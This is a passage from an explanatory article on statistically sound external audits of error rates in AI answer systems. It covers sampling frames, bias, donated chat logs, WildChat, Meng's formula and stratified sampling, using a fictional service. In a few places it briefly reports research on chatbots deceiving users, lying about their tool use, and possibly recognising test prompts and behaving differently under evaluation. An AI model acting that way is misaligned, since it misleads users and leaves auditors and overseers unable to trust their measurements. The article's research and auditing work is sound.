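# Statistically sound external audits of error rates in deployed AI answer systems

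## What an error-rate audit measures

An answer system is a deployed product that replies to users' questions in prose. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The error rate is the share of answers in a stated population that are wrong under a stated rule. An external audit is a measurement of an answer system by people who do not work for its provider and who publish their methods. Nobody can check every answer that a popular product gives, so auditors check a sample and use it to estimate the error rate for the whole population.

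### The product and the model inside it

Providers tend to advertise an answer system by the name of its language model, the trained network that writes the text. A typical chatbot also has hidden instructions from the provider (the system prompt), a router that sends each request to a particular version of the model, a web search tool, a memory of the user's earlier chats, and filters that block or alter replies. The provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

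Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much the parts surrounding a model matter. Between March and May 2026 they tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sending identical prompts through the chat website and through the application programming interface (API), which lets programmers send text to a model directly. They sent each prompt five times, drawing the prompts from nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions. On average the API was 3.4 percentage points more accurate, with gaps from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Rankings could also change. On a social-bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% against 93.9%). Adding publicly circulated copies of the system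 prompts to the API requests barely reduced the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, from 6.5 points to 6.4 in the five models tested this way. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same version of each model, so differences between versions may explain part of the gap. This matters little to an auditor of the website, because its users get whichever version runs there.

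That experiment kept web search off where possible. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 bias and safety questions to ChatGPT's website and the matching API, with search on and off. Search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. They asked each question three times in each condition, and the three answers disagreed for up to 21% of the questions. Because one system can answer the same question differently under the same settings, an error rate describes question-and-answer events, not questions alone.

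None of this makes the product reliably worse than the bare model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found that a fast version of xAI's Grok gave a pseudo-scientific claim a steady score of 75 through the API but bare zeros on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro was more credulous on the website (35.7) than through the API (15.0). *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) found that nominally the same GPT-5.3 model gave health answers with different clinical content through the API and through ChatGPT Health. Because the direction of the difference is hard to guess in advance, an audit has to measure the product itself.

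### Who counts as an external auditor

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "audit" for assessments with deep access to a company's non-public information. They regard outside tests of public products as valuable but insufficient. That seems right for judging a company's safety practices, but an error-rate audit measures the public product itself. Outsiders still lack the provider's log of real questions, so it is hard to know what a fair sample would look like.

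Sources also differ on whether an auditor hired by the company counts as "external". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for auditors the audited organisation hires and "third-party" for those it does not. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply "external" only to overseers with no employment or contractual tie to the company. Because the term is used both ways, readers of a company's announcement of an "external" audit need to check who paid for it.

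### Five things to fix

"It is wrong 9% of the time" sounds like a complete statement about an answer system. It has no definite meaning until the auditor has fixed five things:

1. the system and version, including settings such as web search;
2. the population of questions;
3. the unit counted, for example whole answers or single factual claims;
4. the rule for correctness;
5. the period in which the system gave the answers.

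The list adapts a more general template from *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024), which describes any such task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The template treats the system and the date as part of the "population" (one example is "the current US deployment"). Auditors of products that change every few weeks do better to state both separately.

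Even for a single question, the error rate an audit reports depends on the audit's conditions. In a hypothetical country, the passport fee rose from 80 to 90 crowns on 1 April, and a passport takes three weeks to issue. On 10 April an auditor asks one answer system 100 times, with search on, "What does a passport cost and how long does it take?" All 100 answers give the right waiting time, but nine give the old fee. The auditor scores each answer as a whole, counting it as wrong if it contains any false statement, and reports an error rate of 9%. The table changes one condition at a time; all its numbers are invented.

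| What changes | New condition | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As above | 9% |
| System | Search is off, and the model knows only the old fee | 100% |
| Population | Half the users ask "Is a passport still 80 crowns?", and the system wrongly agrees with 31 in 100 of them | 20% |
| Unit | Single claims: 9 false ones among 200 | 4.5% |
| Rule | An answer must also link to the official fee page, and 30 otherwise correct answers do not | 39% |
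| Period | The auditor asks on 2 April, when most web pages still show the old fee | 64% |

In real audits, the choice of population can shift the error rate by similar amounts. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC news. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the six regional services and 79.3% for Hindi, so the Hindi error rate was about twice the others. When the researchers added a small falsehood to some of the questions for the US and Canada, four leading chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70%. How well each figure describes the chatbots in use depends on how many users write in Hindi or start from a mistaken premise, which the test was not designed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly warn that a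 sample of questions devised to provoke failures will vastly overstate how often a problem occurs in ordinary use.

PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* describes an August 2026 audit by the research firm Empirank in which the error rate depended heavily on the unit counted. A search-enabled OpenAI system had recommended 182 local businesses and made 1,257 checkable claims about them. Only 24 claims (1.9%) were wrong, but they were spread over 20 businesses, so 11.0% of the businesses had at least one wrong claim. Both figures are correct, so a critic and a defender of the product could honestly quote different error rates.

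The measured error rate depends on the rule for what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. It reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Even with a written rule, the rate also depends on which judge applies it. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) had three AI models judge the same 120 conversations for deception by a chatbot. One judge failed 20% of the conversations and another failed 5%.

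Readers of a headline can easily miss when an audit was run. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports on an audit that tested five chatbots in February 2025. The press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), is dated 15 April 2026. Chatbots went through several generations in those fourteen months, so the finding describes the products of early 2025, and a reader in 2026 can only guess whether it applies to current ones.

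### A fictional answer service

The worked examples use a fictional answer service, Marlow, because no real product has a known true error rate. Marlow answers 10 million questions a month, and an answer counts as wrong if it contains any false statement.

| Kind of question | Questions a month | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 7,000,000 | 4% | 280,000 |
| Health, law and money | 2,000,000 | 10% | 200,000 |
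| Breaking news | 1,000,000 | 25% | 250,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 7.3% | 730,000 |

Breaking news makes up a tenth of the questions and about a third of the errors. Marlow's auditors do not know any of the error rates in the table and have to estimate them.

### Chance error and the confidence interval

The simplest sound method is random sampling. If an auditor draws 1,000 of the month's questions so that each has the same chance of selection, the sample will roughly match the whole month in its mix of topics, and also in respects nobody thought to check, such as spelling mistakes or the hour of the day. If 7.3% of the month's answers are wrong, the auditor can expect about 73 wrong answers in the sample, but one draw may contain 66 and the next 80. This variation between draws is called chance error.

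A confidence interval expresses chance error as a range. An auditor who finds 73 wrong answers among 1,000 would report an error rate of 7.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.7% to 8.9%. The 95% describes the method. If 100 auditors each drew their own 1,000 questions and computed an interval in the same way, about 95 of the intervals would contain Marlow's true rate. It does not mean that this one interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, a misreading that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists among 25 common mistakes. If two studies are equally precise, the chance that the second study's estimate falls inside the first study's interval is 83%, and the paper lists the belief that it is 95% as another mistake. Two careful audits of Marlow could therefore publish visibly different rates even if neither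 made a mistake.

Training does not seem to protect people from misreading statistical results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers.

### Bias, and what a larger sample cannot cure

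Greenland and colleagues call the confidence interval a best-case measure of uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the sampling and everything else went as assumed. The interval leaves out bias, which is error that pushes the result in the same direction each time someone repeats the audit.

Suppose Marlow's auditor uses a list of questions written weeks in advance, so it contains no breaking news. Marlow makes 480,000 errors on the remaining nine million questions, a rate of 5.3%. The next table gives the 95% interval an auditor would typically get at each sample size, first from a random sample of all questions and then from a random sample of the incomplete list.

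| Questions sampled | From all questions (true rate 7.3%) | From the list without breaking news |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% to 12.4% | 0.9% to 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% to 8.9% | 3.9% to 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 6.8% to 7.8% | 4.9% to 5.8% |
| 100,000 | 7.1% to 7.5% | 5.2% to 5.5% |

As the sample grows, the estimates in the middle column approach the true error rate, while those in the right-hand column approach 5.3%. The biased audit of 100 questions has an interval wide enough to include the true rate, but the interval for the biased audit of 100,000 is narrow and excludes it. Measured by average squared error, the biased audit of 100,000 questions is about as accurate as a random sample of 175.

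*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, and in April it had been no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points in May, and its uncertainty intervals had contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

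A benchmark score raises the same problem in a milder form. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate precisely and needs a wider uncertainty interval. Neither measures accuracy on users' questions unless someone can show that the benchmark's questions resemble them.

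Bias can also enter after the auditor has drawn the sample. An auditor who collects answers through an API when the public uses a website may introduce a gap like the one Wang and colleagues measured, and a grader who misses a fifth of the wrong answers would lower Marlow's 7.3% to 5.8%. Sampling more questions would not correct either bias.

### From population to stated uncertainty

Every audit has to complete the same chain. For Marlow it would run like this:

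1. **Population.** The auditor states which events the rate describes: all 10 million answers that Marlow gave in one named month.
2. **Sample.** Chance selects 1,000 questions from a list that covers that population, breaking news included.
3. **Collected answer.** The auditor records what Marlow's users receive, with the search, settings and filters that they have.
4. **Judgement.** Someone compares each answer with evidence and applies the written rule.
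5. **Estimate.** The auditor turns the judgements into a rate, here 73 wrong out of 1,000, or 7.3%.
6. **Stated uncertainty.** The auditor publishes the interval, 5.7% to 8.9%, and names the possible biases that it does not cover.

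## Which questions the error rate refers to

The target population is the set of question-and-answer events that an auditor wants the error rate to describe. The sampling frame is the list or log from which the auditor draws questions. For Marlow, the target population might be all 10 million answers in June, and the frame might be a log that leaves out chats users deleted. Auditors can choose any target population, but they usually have to use whatever frame is available.

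When a frame leaves out part of the population, the resulting bias follows a simple formula:

rate in the frame − rate in the population = share missing × (rate in the frame − rate among the missing)

For Marlow's list without breaking news, the bias is 0.10 × (5.3 − 25), or about −2 percentage points. A gap in the frame causes little bias if it is small, or if the missing answers are wrong about as often as the rest. Auditors can often estimate the size of the gap but seldom know the error rate inside it.

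### Counting by question, by user or by harm

Even with a perfect frame, an auditor has to decide how much each answer should count. Suppose 800,000 people use Marlow occasionally and 200,000 use it regularly. The error rate for each kind of question is the same as before, but the two groups ask different questions.

| | Occasional users | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per user each month | 5 | 30 |
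| Everyday facts | 2,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Health, law and money | 1,600,000 | 400,000 |
| Breaking news | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Error rate | 8.5% | 6.5% |

If every question counts equally, the error rate is 7.3%. If every user counts equally, it is 8.1%, because four fifths of the users are in the group with the higher rate. To weight by possible harm, the auditor might count a question about health, law or money ten times as heavily as one about an everyday fact, and a news question three times as heavily. The rate is then 10.1%. Swapping those two weights raises it to 14.7%.

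The rate by question is the share of Marlow's answers that are wrong, and the rate by user is the share of wrong answers that an average user gets. A harm-weighted rate can help a regulator set priorities, but it depends on a value judgement about the weights. If the auditor also publishes the rate for each kind of question, readers can apply their own weights.

OpenAI's researchers used two of these weightings in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They drew two samples from the messages of about 130,000 users. One represented users in proportion to the number of messages they sent, and the other took at most six messages from each user, which kept heavy users from dominating.

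The share of users who receive at least one wrong answer is usually much larger than the error rate. If Marlow's errors were independent, about 46% of its users would get at least one wrong answer in a month. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar gap in 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Depending on the country, an AI judge rated 21% to 26% of conversations as high-risk, but 52% to 62% of users had at least one such conversation. The judge rated safety, not factual accuracy.

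### Provider logs

The provider's log comes closest to the target population, but even a company's own researchers may not sample all of it. Chatterji and colleagues left out deleted chats, closed accounts, business and education plans, logged-out users, and users who gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of model training.

The effect of such gaps on an error rate is hard to predict. If people are more likely to delete chats about their own illnesses, the log will probably make the product look better than it is. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge rated 33–48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions as high-risk, compared with 8–12% of those seeking general health information.

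Outsiders rarely see a log. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, however, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, and that a strict confidentiality order covers it. This may be the best sampling frame any outsider holds, but the confidentiality order makes a published audit unlikely.

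European law may open another route. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists independent audits and data access among the duties that now apply to ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). If researchers get data on the search function only, they will still have no sampling frame for answers that ChatGPT writes without searching.

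### Donated conversations

Users can export their chat histories and give them to researchers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella drew the health conversations they studied from 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people donated this way. Donors hand over a whole history, so they have less opportunity to pick out striking exchanges. They also typed most of the questions before they knew a researcher would read them.

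The weakness of donated conversations is that the donors may not represent all users. The companion paper on the same donors, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's study, reports that two thirds were men and that all of them did paid online micro-work. In India, Brazil and Pakistan, women devoted a larger share of their health conversations to symptoms than men did, so a mostly male sample probably understates the overall risk. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people and accepted only donors with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. This excludes beginners and occasional users, which would lower the measured error rate if they phrase questions less clearly. But heavy users may also ask harder questions, which would raise it.

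Donated histories also contain old answers. The health conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026, so a single rate for all of them combines errors from products several generations apart. An auditor who wants a current rate can either use only recent answers or ask the current system the old questions.

### Public chat collections

WildChat is the best-known public collection. Its creators ran a service that gave free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded and released. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the extended version covers April 2023 to July 2025, and the non-toxic release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

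Karnam and colleagues compared that version of WildChat with their donated chat histories. About 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. WildChat conversations averaged 1.7 turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply), compared with 6.0 among the donors. The researchers also warn that people may ask different things when they know others will read their chats (an observer effect).

Most of these features probably lower the error rate. Short conversations give a system fewer chances to lose track of earlier details, people may withhold their most personal medical questions, and an old collection contains no questions about this week's news. However, the early users of a free research service may have enjoyed trying to trip it up, which could raise the rate.

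ShareGPT, an older collection, consists of conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension. People might share an answer because it is impressive or because it is absurd, so even the direction of the bias is unclear.

### Popular searches, experts' questions and benchmarks

A list of popular web searches covers only part of what people ask a chatbot, though it is easy to obtain and reflects real curiosity. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts "Seeking Information" at 24% of messages, up from 14%. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish this category from "Practical Guidance", which is tailored to the user. A search list would capture information-seeking questions, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, but miss requests for practical guidance, such as a training plan for one particular runner.

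That omission probably lowers the error rate. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their judge the health details that users had revealed in earlier chats, the high-risk share of fitness conversations rose from 28–38% to 55–68%. Popular questions also tend to be easier than rare ones because more web pages answer them. Lists of trending searches would raise the rate, however, because they are full of breaking news.

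Experts can write questions that test important knowledge and have clear answers, but their choices can raise or lower the measured error rate. An expert looking for weaknesses will write unusually hard questions, while one who supplies every relevant detail in tidy prose will make the task easier than a worried user would. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that a model may recognise hand-written prompts as tests and behave differently.

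Benchmarks have the same problems, and their questions are often public, so a model may have been trained on them, which lowers its error rate. Benchmark designers also often keep difficult questions, which raises the error rate, because easy ones do not separate good models from better ones. Sheahan and Carroll note that several benchmarks draw on real conversations from WildChat but select small sets of difficult prompts.

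### Why a huge collection can lose to a small sample

Donated and public chats can run to millions, and it is tempting to think that so many must be representative. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the number of items collected, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured. For an error rate p, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the answers are wrong. The symbol ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being collected and being wrong. Meng calls the three factors data quality (ρ), data quantity (the square root containing N and n) and problem difficulty (σ).

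To derive the formula, let G be 1 if an answer in the population is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let R be 1 if the answer is in the collection and 0 if it is not. The error rate in the collection is the population average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is n/N. Subtracting the true error rate, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by n/N. Writing the covariance as the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations gives the formula. It holds however the answers came to be in the collection, provided the auditor has judged each one correctly.

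Suppose Marlow's users can donate answers to an auditor, and annoyed users are slightly more likely to do so. They donate 1.5% of the wrong answers and 0.96% of the correct ones. The auditor receives 100,000 answers, of which 10,950 are wrong, and reports an error rate of 10.95% with a 95% confidence interval of 10.8% to 11.1%, but the true rate is 7.3%. In the formula, ρ is only 0.014, the data-quantity factor is 9.95 and σ is 0.26, which multiply to an error of about 3.65 percentage points.

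A simple random sample of just 51 answers would have the same average squared error as those 100,000 donations. This number is the effective sample size, and for a large population it is approximately

effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

where f is the share of the population collected, n/N. The absolute number of donations does not appear. If Marlow grew a hundredfold and its users donated at the same rates, the auditor would receive 10 million answers, and they would still be worth about 51 random ones.

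Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps ρ extremely small. For a simple random sample, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), so with 10 million answers ρ is typically around 0.0003 in size. Voluntary donation does nothing to keep ρ that small. In Meng's main example, a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400 would.

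Auditors cannot calculate ρ from the collection itself, because it depends on the answers that nobody donated. They can reweight the collection to match the population's ages, countries or topics, but this helps only with differences they have measured. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse, one of the vaccination surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined, was weighted by education and by race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten percentage points in late May 2021. Researchers could detect that error because official vaccination counts existed. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent to those counts is the provider's private log.

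### OpenAI's test of WildChat

In June 2026 OpenAI used its private data to test WildChat as a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 random conversations from the original WildChat, which dates from April 2023 to May 2024. They removed the last reply from each conversation and had five recent OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new ones. An AI judge checked the new replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rate of each kind with its rate in real ChatGPT use, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

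The predictions were more accurate than the age of the data might suggest. The rates varied by a factor of about 10,000, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. The average error was a factor of 3.6. Predictions from OpenAI's own deployment simulation, which starts from recent private conversations, had errors a little over half as large. The WildChat predictions also preserved some differences between models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of 0.57.

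An auditor of error rates needs far more precision than this. Knowing a rate to within a factor of 11 is useful when a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, but for Marlow's 7.3%, the same factor would allow anything from 0.7% to 80%. The test's 19 categories cover disallowed content, such as extremism and advice on violence, and misaligned conduct, such as lying about the use of tools. The test did not measure overall accuracy, so it does not show that estimates of overall accuracy would be that poor.

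Sheahan and Carroll group "fabricated facts", the category closest to factual error, with five others that they consider most relevant to agent-like tasks, in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. Prediction errors for these six categories were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat's conversations are short and mostly involve no tools, so they don't closely resemble such tasks. An answer system that searches the web before replying also uses a tool, so WildChat may be a weaker guide to such a system than the headline result suggests.

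Outsiders can run the WildChat half of this test on any model, but only the provider can check the results against production. If providers repeated the comparison for factual errors and published the rates for each kind of question, outside auditors could learn how far to trust a public collection such as WildChat.

### When the questions are a chosen task

Some audits do not try to imitate ordinary use. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a widely quoted study published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. Researchers chose 20 news publishers, picked ten articles at random from each, and selected a passage from every article by hand. They gave each passage to all eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600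 replies were incorrect, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

The test exposed a real weakness, since the researchers had picked passages that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. But few people use a chatbot mainly to trace passages, and some of the publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites. The Tow Center acknowledged that the design might not reflect typical behaviour and warned against extrapolating to all models or news organisations. News coverage described the result less precisely. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, summarised it as a failure rate "when citing news", which readers could easily take to mean the links under an ordinary answer. The tools have since changed so much that the figures are out of date.

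A larger test would not have made the Tow Center's figure a general error rate. Fogliato and colleagues make the general point about ASSERT, their August 2026 method for auditing with AI-generated test conversations. They argue that drawing more transcripts reduces uncertainty only about the population that the test design creates. To make a claim about any other population, such as real traffic, auditors need to name that population and justify applying the test results to it.

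Their own deception audit illustrates the problem. It combined six kinds of deception with four kinds of situation and ran five conversations for each of the 24 combinations. GPT-5.5 complied with the rules in 82% of the conversations. That average gives each situation equal weight, however often users encounter it. Conversations generated from the same template may also resemble one another, in which case the 120 conversations contain less information than 120 independent ones would.

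For Marlow, the connecting argument could be a reweighting. An auditor writes three equal sets of questions: one on everyday facts, one on health, law and money, and one on breaking news. If each set is as hard as users' own questions of that kind, the overall error rate is about 13%. According to published usage statistics, the three kinds make up 70%, 20% and 10% of real questions. Weighting the three error rates by those shares gives the correct rate of 7.3%.

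The reweighted figure depends on the assumption that the auditor's questions are as hard as users' questions. If the auditor's questions on health, law and money are harder, and Marlow gets 15% of them wrong instead of 10%, the reweighted figure is 8.3%. The auditor cannot detect this mistake from usage statistics, and would need at least a small sample of real questions on those subjects to compare with the invented ones.

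## Drawing the sample of questions

Once an auditor has a sampling frame, they should select questions from it at random. In a probability sample, every item in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. These chances can be unequal, because an auditor who knows them can correct for them afterwards. The auditor can therefore sample medical questions more heavily, for example, without distorting the overall error rate. Questions picked through complaints or staff flags have no known chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that human graders of deployed AI systems often see conversations picked in these ways.

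### Three designs and one estimator

For a simple random sample, the auditor numbers the 10 million answers in Marlow's monthly log and has a computer pick 1,000 different numbers at random, so each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked.

For a stratified sample, the auditor divides the frame into subgroups, or strata, using something known about every question before the draw, such as its topic. The auditor then:

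1. counts the questions in each stratum;
2. decides how many to draw from each;
3. draws a simple random sample within each;
4. calculates an error rate for each stratum and averages the rates, weighting each by the stratum's share of the frame.

The sorting does not have to be perfect. If software files some news questions under everyday facts, the estimate stays unbiased as long as the auditor uses the software's categories throughout. Bad sorting only makes the strata less useful.

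In an unequal-probability sample, each question has its own chance of being drawn, perhaps in proportion to a risk score, much as financial auditors sample invoices in proportion to their value.

The same estimator works for all three designs. It comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*:

estimated error rate = (1 / N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

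Here N is the number of answers in the frame, and the sum runs over the sampled answers. For each sampled answer, yᵢ is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. Its weight, 1/πᵢ, is the number of answers in the frame that it represents.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples equals the true rate. A wrong answer with a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection adds 5,000 to the sum if it enters the sample and nothing if it does not, so on average it adds exactly 1. A wrong answer with no chance of selection would never add anything, so every answer must have a chance above zero.

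### Dividing 1,000 questions among the strata

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate over repeated draws, and a 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a simple random sample of Marlow's answers, the standard error is √(0.073 × 0.927 / 1,000), or 0.82 percentage points. For a stratified sample it is the square root of

Σ W² × p(1 − p) / n

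where W is a stratum's share of the frame, p its error rate and n the number of questions drawn from it.

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that the standard error is smallest when the sample is divided according to both the size and the spread of each stratum. Proportional allocation, the obvious choice, uses size alone. One more question in a stratum lowers the variance (the squared standard error) by roughly W² × p(1 − p) / n². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a question from the second to the first lowers the overall variance. The reductions are equal when each n is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), the stratum's size multiplied by its spread. For Marlow these products are 0.137, 0.060 and 0.043, which divide 1,000 questions into 570, 250 and 180.

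| Allocation | Everyday facts | Health, law and money | Breaking news | Standard error, overall rate | 95% margin, news rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 700 | about 200 | about 100 | 0.82 points | about ±8.5 points |
| Proportional | 700 | 200 | 100 | 0.80 | ±8.5 |
| Neyman | 570 | 250 | 180 | 0.76 | ±6.3 |
| Equal groups | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.85 | ±4.6 |

Stratifying does little to make the estimate of the overall error rate more precise. Proportional allocation removes only the chance variation in the mix of topics, and differences between Marlow's three topics account for just 6% of the variance. The rest comes from variation between right and wrong answers within each topic. Even Neyman allocation is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,170 questions. Stratifying helps much more with small groups. The margin of error for breaking news falls from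 8.5 points to 6.3. An auditor who cares mainly about comparing topics may reasonably prefer to sample equally from each topic, though this makes the overall estimate slightly less precise.

Better strata can save more of the checking budget. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted benchmark questions into strata by how much a smaller model's repeated answers disagreed, and saved an average of 22.9% of the budget.

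Checking the same number of answers in each stratum gives a less precise estimate when the strata differ greatly in size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a benchmark, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.56 points for equal allocation, 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for Neyman allocation based on the true error rates. By the standard formula, a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was less precise than not stratifying.

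### When the auditor guesses the error rates wrongly

Neyman allocation depends on the error rates that the audit is meant to measure. An auditor has to guess them from an earlier audit or a small pilot, and a poor guess can make the standard error larger than a simpler method would. If Marlow's auditor guesses that the error rate for everyday facts is 1% when it is actually 4%, the formula assigns 403 questions to everyday facts and the standard error is 0.80 points, no better than with proportional allocation. If the guess is 0.25%, the formula assigns them 253 questions and the standard error rises to 0.94 points, worse than with simple random sampling.

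A small pilot can easily produce such a guess, since fifty questions about everyday facts have a 13% chance of turning up no errors. An auditor who took that result literally would assign no further questions to this stratum, which makes up 70% of Marlow's traffic and contains more wrong answers than either of the other strata. Neyman discussed a similar temptation, in a survey of Polish workers, to skip districts where only 5% of people were workers. Those districts could contain as many workers in total as the industrial ones, and the workers' family conditions could be quite different.

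A score that predicts difficulty can mislead in the same way. In one dataset in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), human judges approved only 77% of the items with the highest automatic scores, so their verdicts still varied a great deal within a stratum that appeared to need little checking.

One protection is to set a minimum for every stratum. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audited species labels in Kenyan wildlife records. They divided part of their effort by Neyman's rule and the rest in proportion to the number of unchecked records in each stratum. Neyman himself advised proportional allocation when a survey has to serve many purposes or nobody knows in advance what it will measure. Proportional allocation is a sensible default for a first audit of an answer system, with extra questions for any small group that will have its own published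 rate.

### What the weights do

A typical Neyman sample of Marlow would give these results:

| Stratum | Questions drawn | Wrong answers found | Weight | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 570 | 23 | 12,281 | 282,000 |
| Health, law and money | 250 | 25 | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| Breaking news | 180 | 45 | 5,556 | 250,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 93 | | 732,000 |

The weighted estimate is 732,000 wrong answers out of 10 million, or 7.3%. If the auditor forgets the weights and divides 93 by 1,000, the result is 9.3%. With equal groups, forgetting the weights gives the 13% of the earlier example, and the 95% interval of about 11% to 15% excludes the true rate.

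Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated their satisfaction with chatbots' replies, to demonstrate the problem. They drew samples in which replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if every reply had been equally likely to appear. The 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time, and larger samples did not help.

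### Searching for rare, serious errors

Suppose one Marlow answer in 1,000 contains advice that could seriously injure someone, such as a dose ten times too high. That makes 10,000 dangerous answers a month. A simple random sample of 1,000 answers contains one of them on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none.

The auditor can oversample risky questions instead. Suppose software flags 500,000 questions because they mention doses, symptoms or chemicals, and 8,000 of the 10,000 dangerous answers are to flagged questions. The other 2,000 are scattered among the answers to the 9.5 million unflagged questions. The table shows four ways to divide the sample between the two groups.

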